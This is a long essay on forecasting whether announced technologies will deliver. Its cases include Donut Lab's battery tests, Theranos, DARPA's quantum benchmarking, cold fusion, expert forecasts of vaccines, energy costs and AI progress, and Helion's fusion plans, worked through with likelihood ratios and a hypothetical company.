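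A high energy density does not identify a cell's chemistry either. Amprius, an American company, already sells lithium-ion cells with silicon electrodes that store more than 400 Wh/kg. VTT also did not examine who made the V1.5 cell or whether anyone could make it by the thousand. Evertiq's *U-sväng för Donut Battery* (2026) reports that Lehtimäki does not plan to mass-produce V1.5, because the cell meant for production is a second-generation one.

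A cell from September also doesn't show that the January announcement was true when the company made it. Lambert (2026), in *Donut Lab hits 409 Wh/kg in battery lab test*, argues that the important claim had always been that the battery was ready for production, and that no production vehicle was using it eight months after the announcement.

On the same day, Donut Lab announced two results from Intertek, a testing company. In the first, Intertek drove a steel nail through a fully charged next-generation cell, which remained stable for an hour. This is good evidence about safety. In the second, Intertek found that the next-generation cells were bipolar, meaning that each cell contains several layers connected in series, so their voltages add up.

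In Donut Lab's *Independent test confirms energy density of Donut Battery*, chief technology officer Ville Piippo argued that a bipolar cell "is possible only with a solid electrolyte" and that this "ultimately proves" the batteries are solid-state. Intertek found the layers, but Piippo inferred the solid electrolyte from them. His inference is reasonable, because a liquid that leaks between layers would ruin the cell. But it isn't proof, since Toyota has sold hybrid cars with bipolar nickel-metal hydride batteries, which have a liquid electrolyte.

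The voltages also suggest that V1.5 has a different structure. VTT ran it between 2.3 and 4.25 volts, about what a single layer of an ordinary lithium-ion cell produces. Several layers in series would have produced several times that voltage. The evidence for a solid electrolyte therefore probably comes from a different design than the evidence for 409 Wh/kg.

### Half a gram without lithium

Later in September, Donut Lab published a chemical analysis to answer the accusation that its battery was lithium-ion. Intertek dissolved about half a gram of material from a cell in nitric acid and measured its lithium and sodium content. Evertiq's *Donut Labs batteri testat av Intertek* (2026) reports 3.4 parts per million of lithium and 632 of sodium. Lehtimäki called the analysis independent proof that the battery is neither lithium-ion nor sodium.

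That is right for the material in the acid. A lithium-ion cell needs at least 0.26 grams of lithium to store one ampere-hour, so a 26 Ah cell needs about 6.7 grams. In a 315-gram cell, that is about 21,000 parts per million, about 6,000 times what Intertek found. Measurement error could not explain a gap that size. A sodium cell would need about 22 grams of sodium, or 71,000 parts per million, also far more than 632.

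The meaning of the test therefore depends on where the half gram came from. Donut Lab delivered the material to Intertek already dismantled. Intertek's report includes a sample number but, as Evertiq points out, no serial number or other detail that would link the sample to the V1.5 cell at VTT. Lehtimäki said in a video that the sample came from the same type of cell as in the nail and bipolar tests, but did not mention the energy density test. Evertiq asked Donut Lab about the connection and got no reply.

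The company's own statements make the link between the Intertek sample and VTT's earlier tests more important. Piippo had said that V1.5 has "the same chemistry" as the cells VTT tested, whose voltage and swelling looked like lithium-ion. If the Intertek sample also has that chemistry, Donut Lab has a battery without lithium that behaves like a lithium one in two different measurements. If it doesn't, the analysis does not address Hughes's argument. In *Independent battery analysis issued yet questions remain over the underlying chemistry*, Sandle (2026) notes that the result supports the company's claim without revealing the chemistry.

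In an October cold test, VTT found that the battery kept 97% of its capacity at −30 °C (Sandle, 2026, *Donut Battery cold-weather test points to resilient performance at -30°C*). This supports the lower end of the promised temperature range. Ordinary lithium-ion cells often lose much more capacity in such cold, so the result may also be weak evidence of something unusual inside the battery, depending on how slowly VTT discharged the cell and what type of cell it was.

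Here is where the January claims stood after the cold test:

| Claim in January | Most relevant result | Cell | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Wh/kg | 409.3 Wh/kg in a ten-hour discharge | V1.5 | Up a lot for a single cell, a little for a product |
| Full charge in five minutes | About 80% in five minutes, full in seven to eight | V1 | Down for the exact claim, up for fast charging |
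| 100,000 cycles | No published test of a healthy cell | None | Down slightly, because of the silence |
| Works from −30 to 100 °C | 97% of capacity in the cold, 107% in the heat, but a damaged pouch | V1 in the heat | Up for short use, less for repeated use |
| No lithium | 3.4 parts per million, against lithium-like curves | Unlinked sample, and V1 | Unresolved |
| Solid electrolyte | Bipolar layers | Next generation | Up somewhat |
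| Cheaper than lithium-ion | No published evidence | None | No change |
| Deliveries by 31 March | No production vehicle by September | None | Resolved as no |

### The test that would settle most

In July, before the September results, Johan Kristensson of the Swedish magazine Ny Teknik suggested in Tu.no's *Varsellampene rundt Donut Labs påståtte superbatteri blir stadig flere* (2026) that Donut Lab give its battery to an independent body and let that body run any tests it likes.

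A laboratory could go further and buy a Verge motorcycle from a customer, without telling Donut Lab which one. It would take out several cells, choose one at random, and run every test on that one cell, in this order: weigh it, measure its energy at normal speed, charge it fully in five minutes, cool and heat it, and run it through 1,000 fast cycles. Finally, it would open the cell and identify the electrodes and the electrolyte. It would publish the whole record, whatever the result.

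A test of 1,000 cycles would be enough to learn a lot about the most extreme claim, that the battery lasts 100,000 cycles. Suppose a battery loses capacity evenly and reaches the end of its life when it has lost 20%. One that lasts 100,000 cycles would lose 0.2% in the first 1,000, while one that lasts 2,000 would lose 10%. VTT completed 50 fast cycles in about a day, so 1,000 would take around three weeks.

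If no customer has a motorcycle yet, the next best test is to open the V1.5 cell that VTT measured, labelled DL6. If VTT itself took material from DL6 and found no lithium, the strangest of Donut Lab's claims would become believable, because the same cell would have both the energy density and the lithium-free chemistry. If VTT found thousands of parts per million of lithium, Hughes would be right about the company's best cell too. The test would cost little and would not have to reveal how the cell works, since VTT could publish only the lithium figure.

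Donut Lab would find it hard to justify refusing to open DL6 on grounds of secrecy, because it has already published the same two numbers for a different sample.

### Theranos and stealth research

Donut Lab at least published its laboratory reports. Theranos, the failed blood-testing company, claimed it could run a wide range of tests on only a few drops of blood, and reached a valuation of about $9 billion while publishing almost nothing that other scientists could check.

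Theranos had received admiring coverage in newspapers and business magazines, but John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, could not find its results in the peer-reviewed medical literature. In *Stealth Research*, a commentary published in the medical journal JAMA in February 2015, he called this "stealth research" and argued that outsiders cannot tell whether such work is valid. The commentary did not show that the technology failed. That October, the Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos was running most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines.

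Theranos would have failed nearly every question on the checklist. In July 2015 the FDA cleared one of its tests, for a herpes virus, but the company was offering more than 200. The founder, Elizabeth Holmes, admitted in court that she had added drug companies' logos to reports that Theranos had written itself and sent to a potential partner. A forecaster who sees a famous name on a report should ask that organisation whether it wrote the report.

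The best early test of Theranos came from researchers who bought its product. In 2015 a team at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York sent 60 healthy adults in Arizona for blood tests at Theranos and two large conventional laboratories, and compared 22 common measurements. Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as the other laboratories did. The company could not choose the sample or write the test plan. In 2016 it voided two years of results from its own machine, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

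Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis (2019), in a follow-up also called *Stealth Research*, examined whether Theranos was unusual by counting the scientific papers of health start-ups worth more than $1 billion. Many of the companies had published few or no influential papers. Two of them, the genetic testing firm 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, accounted for nearly half of all the papers. The most valuable companies did not have clearly better publication records than the rest, so a high valuation is weak evidence that anyone has checked the science.

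A thin publication record is only weak evidence against a company, because many of the start-ups that did well had one too. Some of them sold insurance or software, which need fewer papers than a new blood test does. A strong record does not guarantee success either. 23andMe's papers were evidence that its science worked, but they did not show that the business would make money. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2025, after its customers had bought one DNA test and found little reason to buy another.

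### Showing the secret to a few experts

A company with a real secret to protect can show the details to qualified reviewers who promise to keep them private but are free to announce their verdict.

The largest current example is the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 2024. Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to try to solve certain problems that ordinary computers can't. Dozens of companies are trying to build useful ones by quite different methods, and most keep their detailed designs private. DARPA wants to know whether any of these methods can, by 2033, produce a "utility-scale" machine, one whose results are worth more than it costs to run.

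The review has three stages:

- In Stage A, which lasts about six months, a company describes its design for a utility-scale computer, and the reviewers judge whether it is plausible.
- In Stage B, which lasts about a year, the company submits its research and development plan, including the main risks and how it will reduce them. The reviewers look for reasons why the plan might fail.
- In Stage C, the government's team tests the company's hardware and checks whether the full machine can be built and will work as designed.

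DARPA's reviewers come from federal laboratories and universities, and they see quantum companies' proprietary designs, test data and cost estimates, which the public never will. The reviewers also decide what to examine, so a company can't exclude its error rates. Donut Lab, by contrast, wrote VTT's test plans.

DARPA began Stage A with about 18 companies. In November 2025 it named 11 that had moved on to Stage B, including IBM, Quantinuum and IonQ. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already entered the last phase of a smaller predecessor programme in February 2025, and DARPA said that phase had the same goals as Stage C. Companies move through the stages at different times, so a forecaster should check DARPA's current list before relying on a company's announcement.

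Moving to Stage B means that experts found a design plausible on paper, which is less than the press releases suggest. It does not mean that the computer exists or will arrive by 2033, still less that anyone will make money from it.

The more companies pass a review, the weaker the evidence a pass can provide. Suppose the 18 companies had an average 10% chance of building a useful machine by 2033, or 1.8 expected successes. Even if the reviewers rejected no future successes, the 11 companies that passed would have an average chance of about 16% (1.8 divided by 11). More expert reviewers could not raise that average without passing fewer companies. Passing Stage C could be much stronger evidence if few companies do.

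A company's failure is harder to identify than its success. DARPA announces which companies advance but not what it found wrong with the others. A company missing from the list may have failed, withdrawn, never applied, or still be under review. Rigetti, an American quantum company, told investors in November 2025 that it had not advanced to Stage B but would keep working with DARPA and might advance later. Without that statement, an outsider could not have known whether Rigetti had been turned down or was just taking longer.

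Larkfield could arrange something similar on a small scale by letting a potential customer choose and pay three metallurgists. They would learn the alloy's composition under a confidentiality agreement, take samples from the production line, and publish one sentence on whether the alloy will last ten summers. The agreement should require them to publish that sentence even if the answer is no. If Larkfield can veto it, the public will see only a favorable answer and won't know how many panels of metallurgists Larkfield tried before getting it.

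## Weighing experts who say it will not work

Two professors of materials science say Larkfield's alloy will crack before the end of its first summer, and Larkfield's metallurgists say it won't. Both sides know far more about metal fatigue than the forecaster, who can't settle the disagreement by redoing their calculations but still has to decide how much to lower the forecast.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked on the general form of this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert more than another without becoming an expert too, and lists five kinds of evidence:

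- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- the number of other experts who agree with each side
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and professional posts
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

### Trying the five on cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through a palladium electrode in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The jar gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Most physicists didn't believe fusion was the cause, and they were right. Goldman's five kinds of evidence would not all have led a layperson to the same answer that spring.

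In the 1989 dispute over cold fusion, the side with the stronger credentials and track record was wrong. Fleischmann, who claimed to have achieved it with Pons, was a Fellow of the Royal Society and one of the world's leading electrochemists. The number of supporters changed from week to week. In April, Texas A&M and Georgia Tech both announced supporting results, and thousands of chemists applauded Pons at a meeting in Dallas. Georgia Tech withdrew its result within days because heat had affected its neutron detector. On 1 May, at a physics meeting in Baltimore, eight of the nine leading speakers declared the claim dead.

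Both sides had money at stake, so their interests didn't help show who was right. The University of Utah wanted patents and asked Congress for $25 million, while some of the fiercest critics worked on conventional fusion and could have lost their funding.

The arguments were the best guide. When deuterium fuses in the ordinary way, about half the reactions release a neutron, so one watt of heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second. That would kill anyone who stood beside the jar for an hour. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, and the neutron rate they reported was millions of times too low. A layperson could not have calculated the expected rate, but could have seen that the critics had asked a specific question and that nobody had a good answer. Goldman calls this indirect justification. The listener can't judge the arguments but notices that one expert keeps rebutting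 the other without being rebutted. He warns against relying on a quick, smooth delivery, since a practised debater can speak that way without knowing more.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because anyone can check a prediction afterwards. A layperson can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Fleischmann's record was misleading in 1989 because he had earned it in electrochemistry, and the disputed claim was about nuclear physics. The professors' record on metal fatigue would be relevant to Larkfield's alloy, but not to the launch date.

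A critic can also build an impressive record by rejecting everything. Suppose 10 out of 100 companies deliver. A critic who dismisses all 100 is right 90% of the time, but this critic's "no" has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the forecast. A second critic dismisses 80 of the 90 failures and 2 of the 10 successes. This critic is right 88% of the time but is much more useful. Only 2 of the 82 dismissed companies deliver, so a "no" lowers a 10% forecast to 2.4%. Before trusting a sceptic's record, the forecaster should look for something the sceptic said would work.

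Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can weigh expert opinion well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* expresses doubt that such methods reliably lead to better-justified judgements, and Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are open to much the same biases as everyone else. Both objections are stronger against deciding which expert is right than against adjusting a probability. To adjust a probability, the forecaster only needs to know whether the professors would be more likely to object if the alloy were bad than if it were good.

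### Sorting objections by strength

Critics' objections range from "this breaks the laws of physics" to "nobody has ever done this", but newspapers tend to report them all as "experts are sceptical". The ratios below are judgements, not measurements. They hold only if the critic is discussing the right design and the company has not yet answered the objection. Each ratio applies only to the question the objection is about, such as durability or cost.

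| Objection | Example | Ratio | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks a known law | The machine moves more heat than thermodynamics allows | 0.01 | Showing that the critic misread the claim or made a wrong assumption in applying the law |
| It contradicts measured data | Every similar alloy has cracked within 500,000 squeezes | 0.2 | An outside laboratory's measurement of this alloy, past 500,000 squeezes |
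| It needs an unsolved step | Nobody has made joints that last as long as the alloy | 0.4 | A demonstration of that step |
| It costs too much | The alloy costs more than a whole conventional unit | 0.5 | A supplier's binding quote at the planned volume |
| It has never been done | No company has sold such a machine | 0.95 | An account of what has changed since others tried |

The last objection is true of every new technology, including those that succeed. A base rate for novel products already reflects it, so lowering the forecast again would count it twice.

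Companies often reply to a different objection from the one the critic made. For example, if professors say that the joints will fail, a graph showing high efficiency does not address their objection.

Even an argument from a physical law usually contains an assumption about the design. When it is 35 °C outside and 24 °C indoors, an air conditioner can theoretically move up to 27 units of heat for each unit of electricity (297 ÷ 11, the indoor temperature in kelvin divided by the difference between the two temperatures). If a good conventional unit moves 4, Larkfield is claiming 8, well within that limit. But in a real machine, the indoor coil has to be colder than the room and the outdoor coil hotter than the outside air. A critic who assumes coil temperatures of 10 °C and 50 °C, as in many ordinary units, gets a limit of 7.1 and concludes that the claim is impossible. If Larkfield's heat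 exchangers are large enough to work at 15 °C and 45 °C, the limit is 9.6. The critic has the physics right, and the dispute is about the size of the heat exchangers.

### Attacking a design the company doesn't use

Larkfield hasn't named its alloy, so the professors have to guess. They may be thinking of nickel-titanium, which most laboratory coolers of this kind use. Suppose the forecaster gives the alloy a 60% chance of being durable. If it is nickel-titanium, the professors' argument lowers that to 10%. If it is something else, their argument doesn't apply and the chance stays at 60%. With even odds that it is nickel-titanium, the new estimate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60%, or 35%.

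Larkfield could reply that the professors have criticized the wrong design. That may be true, but a company with a bad alloy can say the same. The reply deserves weight if it includes a fact the critics can use, such as "our alloy contains no titanium", which rules out their assumption without giving away the recipe.

Cold fusion shows how the defence that critics lack the details can go wrong. Fleischmann and Pons published few details at first, and some laboratories tried to copy the apparatus from press photographs. When those attempts failed, supporters could fairly say that the laboratories had used the wrong palladium or had not forced enough deuterium into it. But to answer the critics, supporters had to specify conditions under which other laboratories would see the effect. In November 1989 a US Department of Energy panel found the evidence unconvincing. A team funded by Google tried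 again for several years, paying particular attention to the amount of deuterium in the palladium, and reported in 2019 that it had found no sign of the effect.

### Vaccine dates that were too late

Experts who doubt a timetable have a less impressive record. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a June and July 2020 survey that asked 28 vaccine specialists when the American or Canadian public would be able to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Their typical best guess was September or October 2021. Carnegie Mellon University gives their average "soonest" date as June 2021 and their average "latest" date as July 2022. Vaccines reached the general public in late spring 2021, around the average "soonest" date.

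The specialists had also put a 40% chance on the first large trial failing to show a benefit. Laypeople in the same study put it at 55%, but their median dates for public availability, August 2021 in the United States and September in Canada, were slightly more accurate than the specialists'. Kane and colleagues note that press reports, which had mentioned early 2021, were more accurate than the specialists' forecasts.

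In the summer of 2020, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, collected full probability forecasts from 10 specialists and 11 trained forecasters who ranked in the top 1% on the forecasting site Metaculus. In June the combined forecast gave a 12% chance that a vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy by 10 December 2020. McAndrew and colleagues count the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine as having reported 95% on that date. The group's forecasts improved as evidence came in. In June its median date for the first approval in the United States or Europe was May 2021. By September it expected American emergency approval in January 2021, one month later than it happened.

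Dattani (2020) suspected that forecasters had relied on how long vaccines take in "peacetime", and on public statements by experts who were trying to keep expectations down. In 2020 governments paid for factories before the trials had finished, companies ran stages of testing in parallel, and the virus was spreading so fast that trials produced results quickly. The peacetime timelines came from projects with none of these advantages.

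### Energy costs and reusable rockets

The cost of energy technology is a better test, because researchers have been asking experts for numerical forecasts for years. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The forecasts came from experts and from simple models that extend the past cost trend, either over time or as factories produce more. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, partly because the experts' ranges tended to be narrower.

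Expert and model forecasts were both too pessimistic, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from a climate research centre involved in the work. Six related technologies over a decade at most are a small sample, and government support may have cut the costs of several at once, so the researchers don't claim that models always beat experts. For an emerging technology with no cost history, experts may be the only source of forecasts.

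Rocket companies had a commercial reason to doubt SpaceX's plan to land its boosters and fly them again. They also had reason to doubt it because NASA's partly reusable Space Shuttle had cost far more per flight than promised. SpaceX landed its first orbital booster in December 2015 and reflew one in March 2017, but rivals still questioned the economics. In 2018 Alain Charmeau, head of the European rocket maker ArianeGroup, argued that if Europe launched ten times a year and each rocket could fly ten times, its factory would build one rocket a year. In 2020 Tory Bruno, who ran the American rival United Launch Alliance, estimated that boosters would have to average about ten flights to break even.

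Neither calculation was foolish, but by late 2025 SpaceX's most-used booster had flown 30 times. Charmeau's arithmetic was correct for ten launches a year, and SpaceX created demand for more by launching thousands of its own Starlink internet satellites. The doubts about who would benefit hold up better. SpaceX's list price for a launch rose from about $62 million in 2016 to $67 million in 2022, so outside customers have not received most of the savings that enthusiasts predicted.

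### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their predictions on the 38 of 172 questions that have been settled.

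Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the experts had expected 0.60 million. Making every technology forecast slightly more optimistic to correct for expert pessimism would have made these errors worse. Even within AI, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress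 Tournament* found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing and publications.

The institute's later panel of AI experts began in 2025, and 277 experts answered its questions about AI in science between August and September of that year (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings that machines would soon greatly surpass people.

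A figure from an expert survey may measure something other than what a reader assumes. The panel's average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. That is a prediction about panellists' opinions, not a 23% chance of rapid progress. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed its report's wording after readers pointed this out.

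In the newest comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had expected the slowest progress, and AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd writes that if they said something would happen in six months, six to 18 was about right, or one to three times as long as they said. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result fits Todd's earlier position, although the article also scores Todd's own forecasts as too slow.

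### Experts against generalist forecasters

Neither experts nor trained forecasters are clearly more accurate overall. In the 2022 tournament their accuracy was nearly identical, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily have been luck. Experts did better on AI, as they did in Todd's comparison. In the vaccine study the trained forecasters had higher average scores, but only six questions could be scored and the difference was not statistically significant.

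Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving numbers. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. In the vaccine study, the combined forecast of specialists and generalists beat the typical individual on five of the six questions. Someone who can't get a panel together may soon have a cheap substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems now probably match superforecasters on the institute's standard test.

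For Larkfield, this suggests asking the professors about the alloy and a generalist about the launch date, then checking both answers against any available trend or base rate.

### When the doubters were right

The doubts about vaccines, solar panels, rockets and AI were mostly about speed or cost. Earlier vaccines had worked, solar panels already produced electricity, and SpaceX's rivals watched its boosters land. The critics expected past trends to continue, but a great deal of money or a fast-growing market changed the pace. Critics of cold fusion doubted that the effect existed. Their objection combined the top two rows of the table, because it relied on well-tested nuclear physics and on the experimenters' failure to find the expected neutrons.

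The evidence also developed differently. Boosters flew more often and AI scores rose, both in public, where rivals could check, while the evidence for cold fusion got weaker as laboratories improved their instruments.

Pessimists can still be right about a technology whose physics works. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air work, but the experts expected far too much of them. Air capture had hardly begun, whereas solar panels had decades of falling costs and a growing market behind them. An objection about cost therefore deserves less weight if a measured trend already favours the company, and close to full weight otherwise.

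These patterns come from a few famous cases, which can show what kinds of doubt tend to fail but not how often doubters are wrong.

### Why ten critics can count as fewer than two

Goldman shows why ten professors' doubts may not count for ten times as much as one professor's. Suppose the first professor would predict cracking for 80% of alloys that will crack and 40% of those that won't. The prediction doubles the odds of cracking, which lowers the chance that Larkfield's alloy is durable from 60% to 43%. If a second professor agrees because they trust the first, and would do so 90% of the time whether the first was right or wrong, the odds are multiplied by 0.90/0.90, or 1, and the chance stays at 43%. If the second professor makes a separate calculation, and would agree 90% of the time when the first is right but only 60% when the first is wrong, the odds of cracking are multiplied by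 1.5 and the chance that the alloy is durable falls to 33%.

Most groups of critics are somewhere between echoes and independent witnesses. They went to similar universities, read the same papers and are guessing at the same missing facts, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between any two critics' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. If one critic's error has a variance of σ², the average of n critics has an error variance of:

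σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent critics has a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent critics that the group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten critics with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent critics (10 ÷ 6.4). Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, and that limit is 1.67 here. At the same correlation, the more than 20 battery experts who examined Donut Lab's curves would also count as about 1.6.

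As a rule of thumb, the forecaster can raise one critic's likelihood ratio to the power of the effective number of independent critics. If each professor's doubt halves the odds that the alloy is durable, ten independent professors would cut the chance from 60% to about 0.15%, while ten whose judgments have a correlation of 0.6 would cut it to 34%.

A critic from another field can therefore add more than many more from the same field. The first metallurgist counts as 1 independent opinion, and nine more bring the total to only 1.6. An engineer who has run fatigue tests on bridges, and whose errors are unrelated to the metallurgists', would add 1.

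Nobody can measure r for Larkfield's critics, but the forecaster can ask each of them what they looked at. If they all cite the same paper on nickel-titanium, r is high. A critic who started with the company's claims and tried to make them work should count more fully, even if they reached the same conclusion as the others.

Experts' reliability matters as well as their independence. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08. Goldman argues that a smaller group of people can likewise outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and think more independently.

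### What critics gain, and how reporters find them

Founders gain when people believe them, but critics can also gain when people doubt them. Charmeau and Bruno both sold single-use rockets. A professor may be competing with Larkfield for a grant, and a short seller profits when a share price falls. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may arise because companies sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising, but few readers would ignore it, and they should be equally wary when a competitor pays for a study that finds fault.

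The discount should depend on what the interested party would have said anyway. If a compressor manufacturer's engineers would dismiss 90% of rival technologies that work and 95% of those that don't, their dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.95, which is so close to 1 that it is very weak evidence. If they admit that Larkfield's machine might work, the ratio is 0.10/0.05, or 2. An interested critic's concession is therefore much stronger evidence than the same critic's attack, just as a founder's admission of a problem is stronger evidence than the founder's confidence.

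Critics with no money at stake still have reputations to protect. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar power had already done it. A professor who wrongly dismisses Larkfield will probably face little criticism, but one who endorses a fraud may be criticized for years. A critic's public estimate of 2% may therefore be lower than the critic's private one, just as a founder's public 90% may be higher than what the founder privately believes. The remedy for both is to ask for a probability on a precisely worded question and, if possible, a bet.

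Reporters also choose which experts to quote. Suppose a journalist contacts 20 metallurgists and quotes two who think the alloy will crack. If each has a 20% chance of doubting a perfectly good alloy, and they judge independently, the journalist has a 93% chance of finding at least two doubters. With a bad alloy, the journalist would almost certainly find two as well. The quotations are therefore about 0.93 times as likely if the alloy is good as if it is bad, which makes them very weak evidence that it will crack. A report that 15 of the 20 expected it to crack would be much stronger evidence, even after allowing for correlated errors.

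The same selection favours the company when it chooses which admirers to quote in a press release. This selection also leaves out some of the people who know most. An engineer who examined the alloy for an investor has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, whether they advised for or against the deal. The two professors are free to talk partly because Larkfield has never shown them anything.

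## Combining the evidence into one forecast and revising it

Base rates, delays, insiders, silence, tests and critics each give the forecaster a number. Turning those numbers into one forecast takes six steps:

1. Write down the event and its resolution criteria.
2. Break the event into a few links, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded.
3. Give each link a starting probability from a base rate, or from a recorded guess if no record exists.
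4. Multiply the odds on each link by the likelihood ratios for the evidence about that link.
5. Check that no evidence counts twice.
6. Multiply the links together, using low, central and high inputs to get a range.

Splitting a plan into three or four steps is usually enough. A forecaster who splits it into ten and gives each one 80% ends up at 11%, which is low mostly because of the splitting. A company that has completed five hard steps is probably more capable than it looked at the start, so the later steps should get higher probabilities than they would if judged on their own.

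### Counting the founders' optimism twice

The most common double count is adjusting a base rate for something it already reflects. In the invented class of 100 companies that promised a product by a date, 10 delivered on time. A forecaster who starts at 10% and cuts the forecast to 5% because founders exaggerate is counting the exaggeration twice. Founders across the class exaggerated too, and their optimism is one reason so few delivered on time.

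Discounting for optimism makes sense if the forecaster starts from the founder's own 90%. A forecaster who starts from the base rate for announced plans should discount for optimism only if this founder is more optimistic than the others in the class. If 20 of the 100 had promised dates that their own engineers called impossible, and only one of those 20 delivered, the forecast for a founder who did the same would be 5%.

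Forecasters can also count the same news twice. A company that quietly changes its schedule may edit its website and explain the change at a conference, and three newspapers may then report it, but all of these reflect a single change. Forecasters can also count the same evidence in two links. If the professors' doubts have already lowered the chance that Larkfield's alloy works, they shouldn't also lower the chance that a factory using a working alloy opens on time.

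### Helion's promise to Microsoft

Helion Energy, a company in Everett, Washington, is trying to generate electricity from fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. No fusion machine has supplied a power grid. Helion (2023) announced in May that it would sell Microsoft electricity from its first power plant. It expected the plant to be online by 2028 and to reach at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up. The plant, Orion, is now under construction in Malaga, Washington.

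Helion's machine fires two rings of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons, at each other from opposite ends of a tube. Physicists call this kind of ring a field-reversed configuration, or FRC. The rings merge, and magnets squeeze the merged ring until nuclei fuse. The plasma then expands and pushes back against the magnetic field, which drives a current through the surrounding coils and into the capacitors that powered the pulse. Most other fusion designs use heat to make steam and turn a turbine.

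The contract gives Helion a financial reason to start generating on schedule. If it is late, it must pay penalties to Microsoft and to Constellation, the firm marketing the power, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft and Helion want to build the world's first fusion plant*, which does not give the amounts.

"Supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028" needs stricter wording, because Orion will draw electricity from the grid to charge its capacitors. A plant that took 10 megawatt-hours and returned one would still have supplied some electricity. This forecast resolves as yes if, by 31 December 2028, Orion has sent more electricity to the grid than it took over some 24-hour period, and Microsoft, Constellation or the grid operator has confirmed it. Otherwise, it resolves as no.

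### What became of Helion's earlier dates

Some of the early dates come from a weak source. SNS's *Profile on* (2025) reprints a list that a Reddit user compiled from old news stories, and the reporters may have made the company's statements sound firmer than they were. The list quotes David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, as saying in 2014 only that the company hoped for a net energy gain within three years "if our physics holds." Popular Science's *Microsoft thinks this startup can deliver on nuclear fusion by 2028* reports a similar estimate from 2015. It adds that in 2023 a Helion representative would not say whether the company had met that estimate, but explained that the early timelines were based on faster fundraising.

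| Date of statement | Goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Net energy gain within about three years | No published result |
| 2015 | A 50-megawatt pilot plant by 2019 | Not built |
| 2018 | Break-even in less than three years | No published result |
| 2021 | Net electricity from Polaris, the seventh prototype, as soon as 2024 | Polaris started running in 2024, and Helion later dropped "net" |
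| July 2025 | Electricity of any amount from Polaris in 2025 | No published result |

S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025) gives the July 2025 goal, quoting a spokesperson who expected Polaris to "demonstrate electricity this year". The results Helion announced in February 2026 covered temperature and fuel.

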